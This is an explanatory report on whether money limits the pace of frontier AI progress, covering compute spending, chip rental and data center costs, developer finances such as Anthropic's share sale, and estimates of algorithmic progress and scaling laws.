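# Capital and investment as limits on the pace of AI capability growth

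## How money becomes AI capability

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. AI developers, the companies that train them, need researchers, data and compute, and compute usually costs the most. Compute is the computing capacity used to train, test and run models. It can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), in chips, or in the electrical power the chips draw, and the largest users now draw gigawatts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, though not all of it is for AI. Because the sums are so large, the supply of money may determine how fast AI systems improve.

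Money buys compute, and compute and research together produce more capable models. Customers pay more for these models because they can do more with them, and that revenue, or the hope of it, attracts money for more compute. Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, calls this cycle a flywheel. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists the company's compute alongside its annualized revenue: 0.2 gigawatts and $2 billion in 2023, 0.6 gigawatts and $6 billion in 2024, and about 1.9 gigawatts and over $20 billion in 2025. Revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt in each of the three years.

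The fit is striking, but Friar speaks for a company that raises money on this claim, and three pairs of figures are not enough to show whether compute drives revenue or revenue drives compute. More chips let OpenAI serve more customers, whose payments help buy more chips. At Anthropic, the developer of Claude, revenue has followed compute much less regularly, which shows that a given amount of compute does not bring in a fixed amount of revenue. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the prospectus for the company's public share sale. Anthropic had bought the capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and then demand surged.

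A given amount of spending does not bring a fixed amount of capability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the data center boom as a bet by developers that compute will stay important. It says progress could plausibly slow by 2030 because of limited data or energy, but could also plausibly speed up sharply because AI systems start to help with AI research. Some gains need hardly any new hardware. OpenAI reports in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive puzzles, after engineers changed how the surrounding software kept earlier reasoning and managed context. The model was the same, and it produced one-sixth as much output.

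Expected revenue matters as much as current revenue, because AI companies need capital before the revenue arrives. In November 2026, Anthropic closed a sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion, a small part of which went to founders selling their own stock (Anthropic, 2026). The company's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Investors therefore paid nearly three times the company's nine-month revenue for a share in what it may earn later.

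### Three uses of the same chips

A developer uses compute in three ways. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Experiments come before it and include smaller runs that test ideas, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running a finished model for customers.

The final training run takes only a small part of an AI developer's research budget, although it gets most of the public attention. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These figures are rough because Denain and Wu inferred the cost of each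 run from its estimated number of operations, an assumed chip efficiency and an assumed rental price. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of operations is probably lower than their share of spending. Even so, staying at the frontier costs several times as much as one training run, perhaps ten times. Followers may need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leader which ideas work, but three companies are too few to confirm this.

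The share of compute that goes to serving users varies widely between companies and years. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on serving in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. In 2025, serving took about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Anthropic, serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of an $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66 percent, Tom's Hardware calculated.

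A developer's research and its service to customers draw on the same stock of chips. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and adds that customers want more than is available. Chips used to serve customers earn money right away, while chips used for experiments earn nothing until the work produces a better model, and perhaps not even then. A developer can rent extra capacity at short notice, but at a higher price per unit. If cash runs short, it therefore has a reason to move chips from research to serving customers, and its models could then improve more slowly even while its total compute keeps growing. A developer with rich backers can do the reverse, turning customers away to keep chips for research.

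### Who pays whom

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, mostly from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, by many definitions, Oracle. They also rent from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out AI chips bought largely with borrowed money. Google and Meta are both hyperscalers and AI developers, so their research divisions use the parent company's machines.

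| Party | Gets money from | Pays money to |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Customers, shareholders, lenders | Hyperscalers and neoclouds for compute; staff |
| Hyperscalers | Older businesses such as advertising and retail; cloud customers, AI developers among them; bond buyers | Chip makers, builders, power companies; AI developers, in return for shares |
| Neoclouds | AI developers and hyperscalers that rent chips; lenders; shareholders | Chip makers, data center owners, lenders |
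| Chip makers | Hyperscalers, neoclouds, other firms | Chip factories; sometimes their own customers, in return for shares |
| Lenders | Interest and repayments | Any of the above, or a separate company that owns chips |
| Shareholders | Dividends, or a gain when they sell | Any of the companies above, in return for shares |

Much of the money ends up with the chip makers. Nvidia, the largest, took in $107.6 billion from data centers in one quarter of 2026, about $60.1 billion of it from hyperscalers, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the German stock-market site Aktiencheck.

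One company often appears in several rows of the table. Amazon, for example, has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Amazon also resells Claude to its cloud customers for a fee and builds competing models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* traces these ties and reports that the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment can come back to it as sales.

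Lenders can finance the chips an AI developer uses without lending to the developer. In a deal named Big Sky, a company set up for the purpose borrowed $35 billion, bought chips and rented them to Anthropic. The chip maker Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt.

### The accounting terms, with an invented company

Suppose a small AI developer earned $5 million in January and $1 million more each month, reaching $16 million in December. Its revenue for the year was $126 million, but its run rate, the latest month's revenue scaled up to a year, was $192 million. Both figures are correct, and a growing company will naturally prefer to quote the higher one. The gap can be large in practice. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), after booking $4.6 billion over the year.

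Tansy paid $100 million for staff, power and other running costs, which left $26 million of cash from operations. It also bought $90 million of servers, which is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on assets that last for years. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capex. Tansy's was -$64 million, and it had to cover that shortfall from savings or with money from shareholders or lenders.

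Its accounts would nonetheless show a profit, because accountants spread the cost of servers over their working life. If the servers last five years, only $18 million of the $90 million counts as an expense this year, leaving a profit of $8 million before interest and tax. A company can therefore be profitable and still need outside money for its next purchase. Much bigger firms are also spending more cash than their operations generate. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of about minus $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Financial Times* figures reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

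In December Tansy signs a contract to rent compute for $60 million a year for five years from 2028, whether or not it uses the machines. The contract is a $300 million purchase commitment, none of which appears in the year's capex or free cash flow. If running costs do not change, Tansy will have $92 million a year to pay the rent if revenue holds at December's pace, but only $28 million, which is not enough, if revenue falls by a third. A News reported that Anthropic's commitments for compute and infrastructure stood at about $895.4 billion in November 2026, with about $70 billion due within twelve months.

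Renting servers moves capex from one company's books to another's. If Tansy had rented its servers, its own capex would have been zero and the cloud company would have recorded the purchase. Adding the developers' compute bills to the hyperscalers' capex therefore counts some chips twice.

### When money is the binding limit

A binding limit is the input whose shortage sets the pace, so more of the other inputs would not speed progress. Money limits a developer if another billion dollars would give it more compute running a year later. But if the developer would get that compute only by outbidding a rival for existing chips, the industry as a whole would gain nothing, and chips limit the industry.

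An AI developer can expand its compute faster than the industry as a whole for a while by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which leaves them room to do this. As a simple illustration, if their combined share started at 20 percent and grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. From then on, chip production would limit their growth, and growing faster would require far more spending across the industry.

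"Money is the limit" can describe two different situations, and people easily confuse both with a third in which money is not the limit.

A company may find that nobody will lend or invest the money it needs on any terms it could meet. Developers fear this enough to plan around it. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company goes bankrupt if it buys compute for tenfold yearly growth and grows only fivefold. A developer that shares this fear will order less compute than it could pay for today, so fear of a future shortage of money can already slow capability growth.

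Financing may also be available but too expensive. Suppose Tansy borrows its missing $64 million. At 5 percent interest, it pays $3.2 million a year and keeps most of its $8 million profit. At 15 percent, it pays $9.6 million and loses money, so it would do better not to buy the servers. Selling shares also becomes more expensive when a company's valuation falls, because it must give up a larger stake to raise the same amount. Prospective investors put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026 and at $1.2–1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. To raise $80 billion, the company would have had to sell 4 percent of itself at $2 trillion and more than 6 percent at the lower valuation. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which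 serves central banks, reports that the cost of insuring hyperscalers' debt against default has risen, most steeply for those with weaker credit ratings. Spending continued despite these costs. Anthropic's sale went ahead above its planned price range, and WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised, including private placements, at more than $107 billion.

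In the third situation, money is plentiful but chips or power are scarce. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of roughly $141 billion it had ever raised, and still could not meet its customers' demand for compute. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because other suppliers delivered capacity late. Without that explanation, the cut would look like a shortage of money or of willingness to spend. Extra money in such a market mainly raises prices. Epoch AI wrote in May that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent so far in 2026.

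Whether chips or money limit a developer can differ by year as well as by company. The cash Anthropic held in June would cover nearly twice the $70 billion due over the following twelve months, but only about a seventh of everything it has promised to pay. Chips may therefore limit the company in 2026 and money in 2029. A developer can also slow down for other reasons, such as safety. Amodei pledged at the share sale to pace training and deployment for as long as safety requires.

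### The order of judgement

Judging whether money limits the pace of AI capability growth takes several steps. The first is to find how much compute a given sum buys, and the second is to estimate how much capability growth would slow if spending grew more slowly. If the effect is small, the remaining steps matter less. The next steps are to estimate the ceiling on total spending and to establish where the money comes from and on what terms. Money can then be compared with chips and power as a limit, for a stated year and company. Because present funding may not last, the final step is to check whether developers' revenue covers the compute they use and have ordered.

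Self-funding raises two separate questions. The first is whether AI revenue could pay for the compute that produces the industry's next growth, without outside money. The second is whether a single AI system could earn and direct enough money to pay for its own running or growth without a human funder. Either could happen without the other, since the industry could finance itself while people controlled every account in it, and one system could cover its server costs while the industry still depended on investors. Both questions bear on human control of AI, because whoever supplies the money can refuse to supply more.

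## Working out how much compute a sum of money buys

The smallest unit of compute that people trade is the chip-hour, the use of one AI chip for one hour. One of the largest training runs of 2024 would take about 200 million chip-hours on the chips of that time, and a one-gigawatt data center supplies about 4 billion a year. The price per chip-hour should be roughly the same at all three scales, so each price can be used to check the others.

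### An hour on one chip

The usual yardstick is the H100, a chip that Nvidia began selling in 2022. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual neocloud rental deals stood at $2.74 per chip-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Large customers negotiate privately, so advertised prices overstate what they pay.

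Rental prices have also risen. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a dollar bought 28 percent fewer hours on the same chip. Newer chips cost more per hour but do more work in that time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at $3.68 an hour in April 2026.

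An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a training job achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs about 1.4×10¹⁸ operations an hour. At $2.74 per chip per hour, $1 billion buys about 5×10²⁶ operations.

### A training run

The largest training runs of 2024 used about 3×10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $570 million at that rent. A developer that owns its chips can calculate a much lower cost for the same work, because it keeps the chips afterwards.

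Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, charged each run only for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted. They assumed that progress in chips cuts the value of existing hardware by 28 percent in a year. Their formula is:

cost of run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The value per chip includes a share of the server and networking, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate at which the hardware loses value. A three-month training run on a new $1 billion system would therefore cost about $80 million, plus electricity. By this method, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. The $40 million figure is useful for comparing models, but someone had to raise the $800 million before training could begin. Estimates based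 on cloud rental prices were about twice as high as those from the ownership method.

The AI chips made up 44 percent of hardware and energy costs on average, the rest of the server 29 percent, networking between servers 17 percent and energy 9 percent. Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of the building that houses the servers. For four models they also estimated staff costs, including pay in shares, at 29–49 percent of the whole development cost.

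Those staff shares are probably too high for 2026. Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, whereas Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI in 2024 imply about ten times. At Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, compute costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*.

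The cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### A gigawatt data center

A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. The estimate is for a site that an American hyperscaler owns and fills with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 systems.

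To add up-front and running costs, Epoch AI converts each purchase into a yearly charge that repays it with a return on capital over its life. The charge per dollar is:

r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI uses a yearly charge of about 24 cents per dollar spent on servers and networking and 13 cents per dollar spent on the longer-lived building. The whole site then costs $8.5 billion a year.

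SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 chips of the slightly newer GB300 type, or 480,000 per gigawatt. Dividing $8.5 billion by 480,000 chips and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an owner's cost of about $2.02 per chip-hour. The chip count and the site cost refer to slightly different chips, so the cents in the table below are approximate. The dollar figures follow from Epoch AI's inputs, and the last column gives the averages from Cottier and colleagues.

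| Item | Owner's chip-hour | One-gigawatt site | Final training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, including chips and memory | $1.21 | $21 billion up front | 73% |
| Networking | In the next row | In the next row | 17% |
| Building, power equipment and cabling | $0.60, with networking | $17 billion up front, with networking | Left out |
| Electricity | $0.14 | $0.6 billion a year | 9% |
| Staff, maintenance, tax, land and water | $0.07 | $0.3 billion a year | Left out |

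Electricity is a small part of the site's cost, even though power is hard to obtain. Doubling its price would raise the yearly cost by only about 7 percent. Construction costs matter somewhat more. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts construction of a 400-megawatt site at about $4 billion in the United States and $2.4 billion in China. China's saving of $4 billion per gigawatt is about a tenth of Epoch AI's up-front total, and less efficient chips could easily cancel it.

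Memory does not have its own row because the price of the chips and servers already includes most of its cost. The fast memory packaged with AI chips made up 63 percent of their component costs in Epoch AI's latest figures, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Component costs are well below the sale price because the chip designer adds a large margin.

Cost estimates per gigawatt also differ because some count only the power of the computing equipment, while others count the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

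Newer equipment raises the price of a gigawatt of data center capacity again. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a site with Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that would pay for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. Compute can still get cheaper if the new chips do enough extra work per gigawatt.

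### Buying, leasing and renting

A developer that buys everything pays the full $38 billion early and carries the risk that the chips lose value. It can instead buy the chips and lease the building, which lowers the first payment but adds rent to the running costs. Creative Strategies notes that revenue must then repay only the equipment, so an owned site may not pay back as quickly as a leased one.

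Renting chips takes the least money up front. Short rentals run from an hour to three months, and the customer can stop paying when the work ends. AI developers sign longer contracts, of four or five years, for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts or more, according to SemiAnalysis, and some now pay over 20 percent in advance. The developer then takes on much of the owner's risk, because it owes the rent even if cheaper chips appear. The owner can borrow against the contract.

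Whether owning or renting chips is cheaper depends mostly on how often a developer will use them. If owning costs $2.02 for every hour, whether or not the chips are used, and renting costs $3.68 for each hour of use, owning is cheaper above about 55 percent use. This comparison makes owning look better than it is for a young company, which pays more for capital than a hyperscaler does and may not know what it will need in four years.

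A few companies can also design their own chips. In Epoch AI's data for late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at Nvidia's selling price.

### How long chips last and how often they work

Chip lifetime affects the yearly cost more than electricity or land does. In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The longer lifetime lowers the cost per chip-hour from about $3.10 to about $1.70.

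Investors disagree about which lifetime is realistic. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that AI chips have an economic life of two to three years, while most operators depreciate them over five or six. CoreWeave uses six, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. Hashrate Index reports Burry's estimate that the major spenders would understate depreciation by about $176 billion over 2026–2028. Amazon shortened the life of some servers from six years to five because AI was developing faster, and ARPU reports that the change cut a year's operating income by about $700 million.

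Rental prices so far support the longer accounting lives. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that every chip model it tracked rented for 9 to 143 percent more than six-year straight-line depreciation would imply, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than in January. But these prices reflect a shortage. Old chips earn well while new ones are sold out, and their rents could fall quickly once new ones are available, long before the old chips stop working. The accounting life does not change the cash paid for a chip, so a buyer should estimate how long the chip will earn more than it costs to run.

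An idle chip costs almost as much as a busy one, so the cost of a useful hour is the hourly cost divided by the share of hours in which the chip does useful work. At $2.02 an hour, a useful hour costs $2.85 if the chip does useful work 71 percent of the time and $4.04 if it does so 50 percent of the time.

A busy chip can also waste capacity. Serving software handles many requests on a chip at once, but a long request fills much of the memory and delays the short ones. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) examines an hour of peak traffic in one region at Microsoft. Sending short, medium and long requests to separate groups of chips roughly halved the number of chips needed. Long requests were fewer than 9 percent of the total but used over 60 percent of the chips, and each cost about 26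 times as much as a short one.

If the same saving held across a gigawatt site that served only such traffic, it would free capacity worth about $4 billion a year, but one hour of data from one region is weak evidence for so large an estimate. The study does show that counting requests is a poor way to forecast spending. In its example, 10 percent more traffic requires 2.75 percent more hardware if all new requests are short and about 72 percent more if all are long.

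### Splitting growth into money and better chips

Price-performance is the amount of compute one dollar buys, so compute is spending multiplied by price-performance. Their growth factors multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's chip sales data allow this calculation for each year. Buyers spent about $39 billion on the AI chips it tracks in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2024, spending tripled and performance per dollar rose by 23 percent, so the compute sold grew 3.8-fold, mostly because of higher spending. From 2024 to 2025, spending rose by 63 percent and performance per dollar by 91 percent as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Compute sold still tripled, but better chips contributed more to the growth than higher spending did. On average, performance per dollar has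 grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent.

Individual training systems have grown faster than the market. In 2024 the largest had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4–5 billion to build. The site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses was due to have 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, at a cost of roughly $22–35 billion. Cost rose about 6-fold over those two years, while the compute such a system can put into one model rose about 14-fold, from 3×10²⁶ to 4×10²⁷ operations. Price-performance therefore improved about 2.3-fold. This is close to the 2.2-fold improvement given by both a separate estimate for whole data centers and a growth rate of 49 percent a year over two years.

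If spending stayed flat, compute would grow only 2.2-fold every two years. Another 14-fold increase would then take about 3.35 two-year periods (ln 14 ÷ ln 2.2), or nearly seven years instead of two. Epoch AI's confidence interval for chips gives a range of five to nearly nine years. If spending kept growing 6-fold every two years, the largest system would cost about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030, assuming anyone could raise that much.

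Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a broader check. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. Multiplying 3.5 by the chip trend's 1.49-fold annual gain in compute per dollar gives 5.2, close to the growth in compute. The match is partly luck, because the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023. The calculation also needs a single definition of spending. Training for six months instead of three doubles a model's compute and the rent, but doesn't change the price of building the system. The chip trend also excludes 2026, when rents and memory prices rose sharply. A developer paying more to rent the same H100s got less compute per dollar that year.

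### Mistakes in reading the totals

Headlines often report plans as if companies had already spent the money. Bengio and colleagues write only that developers have "announced" hundreds of billions of dollars in data center investments. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater site would cost over $100 billion by completion, with the first phase running in March 2026 and the last in September 2027. Counting the whole sum in one year would overstate that year's compute several times over. Phrases such as "up to" and "over the next five years" indicate that a figure is a maximum or a multi-year total. A company's cash flow statement lists what it has actually spent, as purchases of property and equipment.

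Double counting is harder to spot because every figure in the total may be correct. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a hyperscaler rents a cluster from a neocloud and resells the compute to an AI developer. The same chips then appear in the neocloud's capex, the hyperscaler's purchase commitments and the developer's compute bill. Counting each site once, in the accounts of whoever owns the chips, avoids this error.

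Higher memory prices can raise spending without adding compute. SemiAnalysis reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Memory makers had earlier received about $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on estimates by the brokerage Bernstein. If all of that memory became six times as expensive, a gigawatt would cost about $5.5 billion more for the same compute. The real increase may be smaller where buyers had fixed prices in advance, or larger because server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Comparing capex with the number of chips delivered, or with the megawatts switched on, shows whether compute grew as fast as spending.

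Most capital expenditure does not pay for training frontier models. St. Amant and colleagues cite a projection that the five largest hyperscalers will spend more than $700 billion in 2026, about 75 percent of it on AI. That is $525 billion for AI, but Epoch AI judges that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic use 17.5 percent of the compute this money buys, in line with their share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, their portion is worth about $92 billion. If half of that goes to serving customers and a tenth of the rest to final training runs, those runs account for less than $5 billion, or under 1 percent of the original $700 billion. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the shares come from different years and companies.

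## Estimating how far slower spending would slow capabilities

A developer that stops raising its compute budget will still release better models, because chips keep delivering more computation per dollar and researchers keep finding better methods. How much its progress slows depends mostly on whether researchers can find those methods without using more and more compute, and experts disagree about that. Published estimates imply that a two-year freeze in spending growth would delay progress by between less than two months and about a year and a half.

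### Why compute improves models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) builds on the law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

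If α and β are both 0.3, a model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, has half as much of this avoidable error. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so halving the error this way takes a hundred times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of a hundred.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do for a user. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 standard tests to place 179 models on one capability scale. Capability on this scale rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

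capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods and data. The slope k averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A tenfold increase in compute therefore equals about eight months of progress at that rate.

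The returns look better when capability is measured by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, developed this measure for software tasks. By the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, a gain of 0.39 units multiplies the time horizon by about four. Customers who pay for the length of work they can hand over may not see diminishing returns.

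Developers also spend compute on reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. They train the model to reason by rewarding it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and each answer then takes more compute too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute.

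It was unclear in 2025 how far reasoning training could raise capabilities. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) cited an experiment in which reasoning-trained models beat their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem. The base models did better once each had enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. The training may therefore have brought out abilities the base models already had. Yet every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 in Ho and colleagues' data was a reasoning model, and the yearly capability gain had roughly doubled since spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units.

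Progress also requires compute for experiments, which take most of a developer's research budget. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, according to Epoch AI. Other ideas work only in large models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably not have helped GPT-2, so nobody could have shown its value cheaply in 2019.

### How fast methods improve

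Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given capability falls. A rate of 6 means a developer can match this year's model next year with a sixth of the compute. The term is a little misleading because much of the gain comes from better training data.

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at between 3- and 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of them, including a guess by Amodei. Another of the three comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured the price of running models instead of the compute used to train them. That price fell 5- to 10-fold a year for a given test score, and about 3-fold a year after the researchers removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used time horizons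 to estimate about 3.5-fold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher figure. It grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten tests, then tracked the least compute that any developer had needed to reach each score. A weighted average of the resulting rates was about 60× per year, and the median was 16×.

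| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training on text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Compute needed for a given time horizon | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a given capability at the frontier | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with a capability that exists; forecast for the next year | 20 | 2–200 |

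The ranges are wide partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, which leaves few models to study, so small choices change the result. Ho and colleagues got a factor of 4 when they took the value of k from the Llama 2 models and 20 when they took it from Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference. MIRI's rates for single score levels ran from 2 to 30,000. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high result. The author reran the analysis without them, which lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16.

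MIRI's figure also differs from the others because it applies to developers that are catching up. Such a developer knows that the goal is reachable and can train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, while the leader has no stronger model to copy. The estimate by Ho and colleagues is more useful for judging how a shortage of money would affect the frontier, because it separates out the part of the leaders' gains that came without extra compute. They put that part at about 0.3 of the 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5.

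Better methods would then account for a little over half of progress. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives informal estimates of 50 and 55 percent, though the first is Ho's own, so it adds little independent support. Their share seems to have risen, since *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that compute had mattered more over the previous decade.

### Whether better methods need more compute

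If methods would have improved just as fast without more compute, developers short of money would lose less than half of their progress. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested part of this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by retraining small models with and without the main inventions since 2012. They found that most of the inventions saved little compute. Together, the ones they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

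The largest saving in compute came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This saving grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loose target for loss, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text are projected to explain 88 percent of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured in logarithms. On this evidence, much of what looks like steady invention is the growing benefit of these two changes as developers scaled up. If compute stayed flat, that benefit would stop growing.

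The projection extrapolates from training runs of at most 10¹⁸ operations to runs of 10²³, and the largest runs of 2024 were thousands of times bigger still. The experiments also left out improvements in data and reasoning training. Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved during a year when training compute grew little, an improvement that better data explains more easily than scale does.

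Economists frame the dispute as whether more research labour can substitute for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this from developers' research compute and wages and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour could replace compute fairly easily. In the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could hardly replace compute at all. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, argues for the first answer and for a good chance that AI systems doing AI research could speed up progress on fixed hardware.

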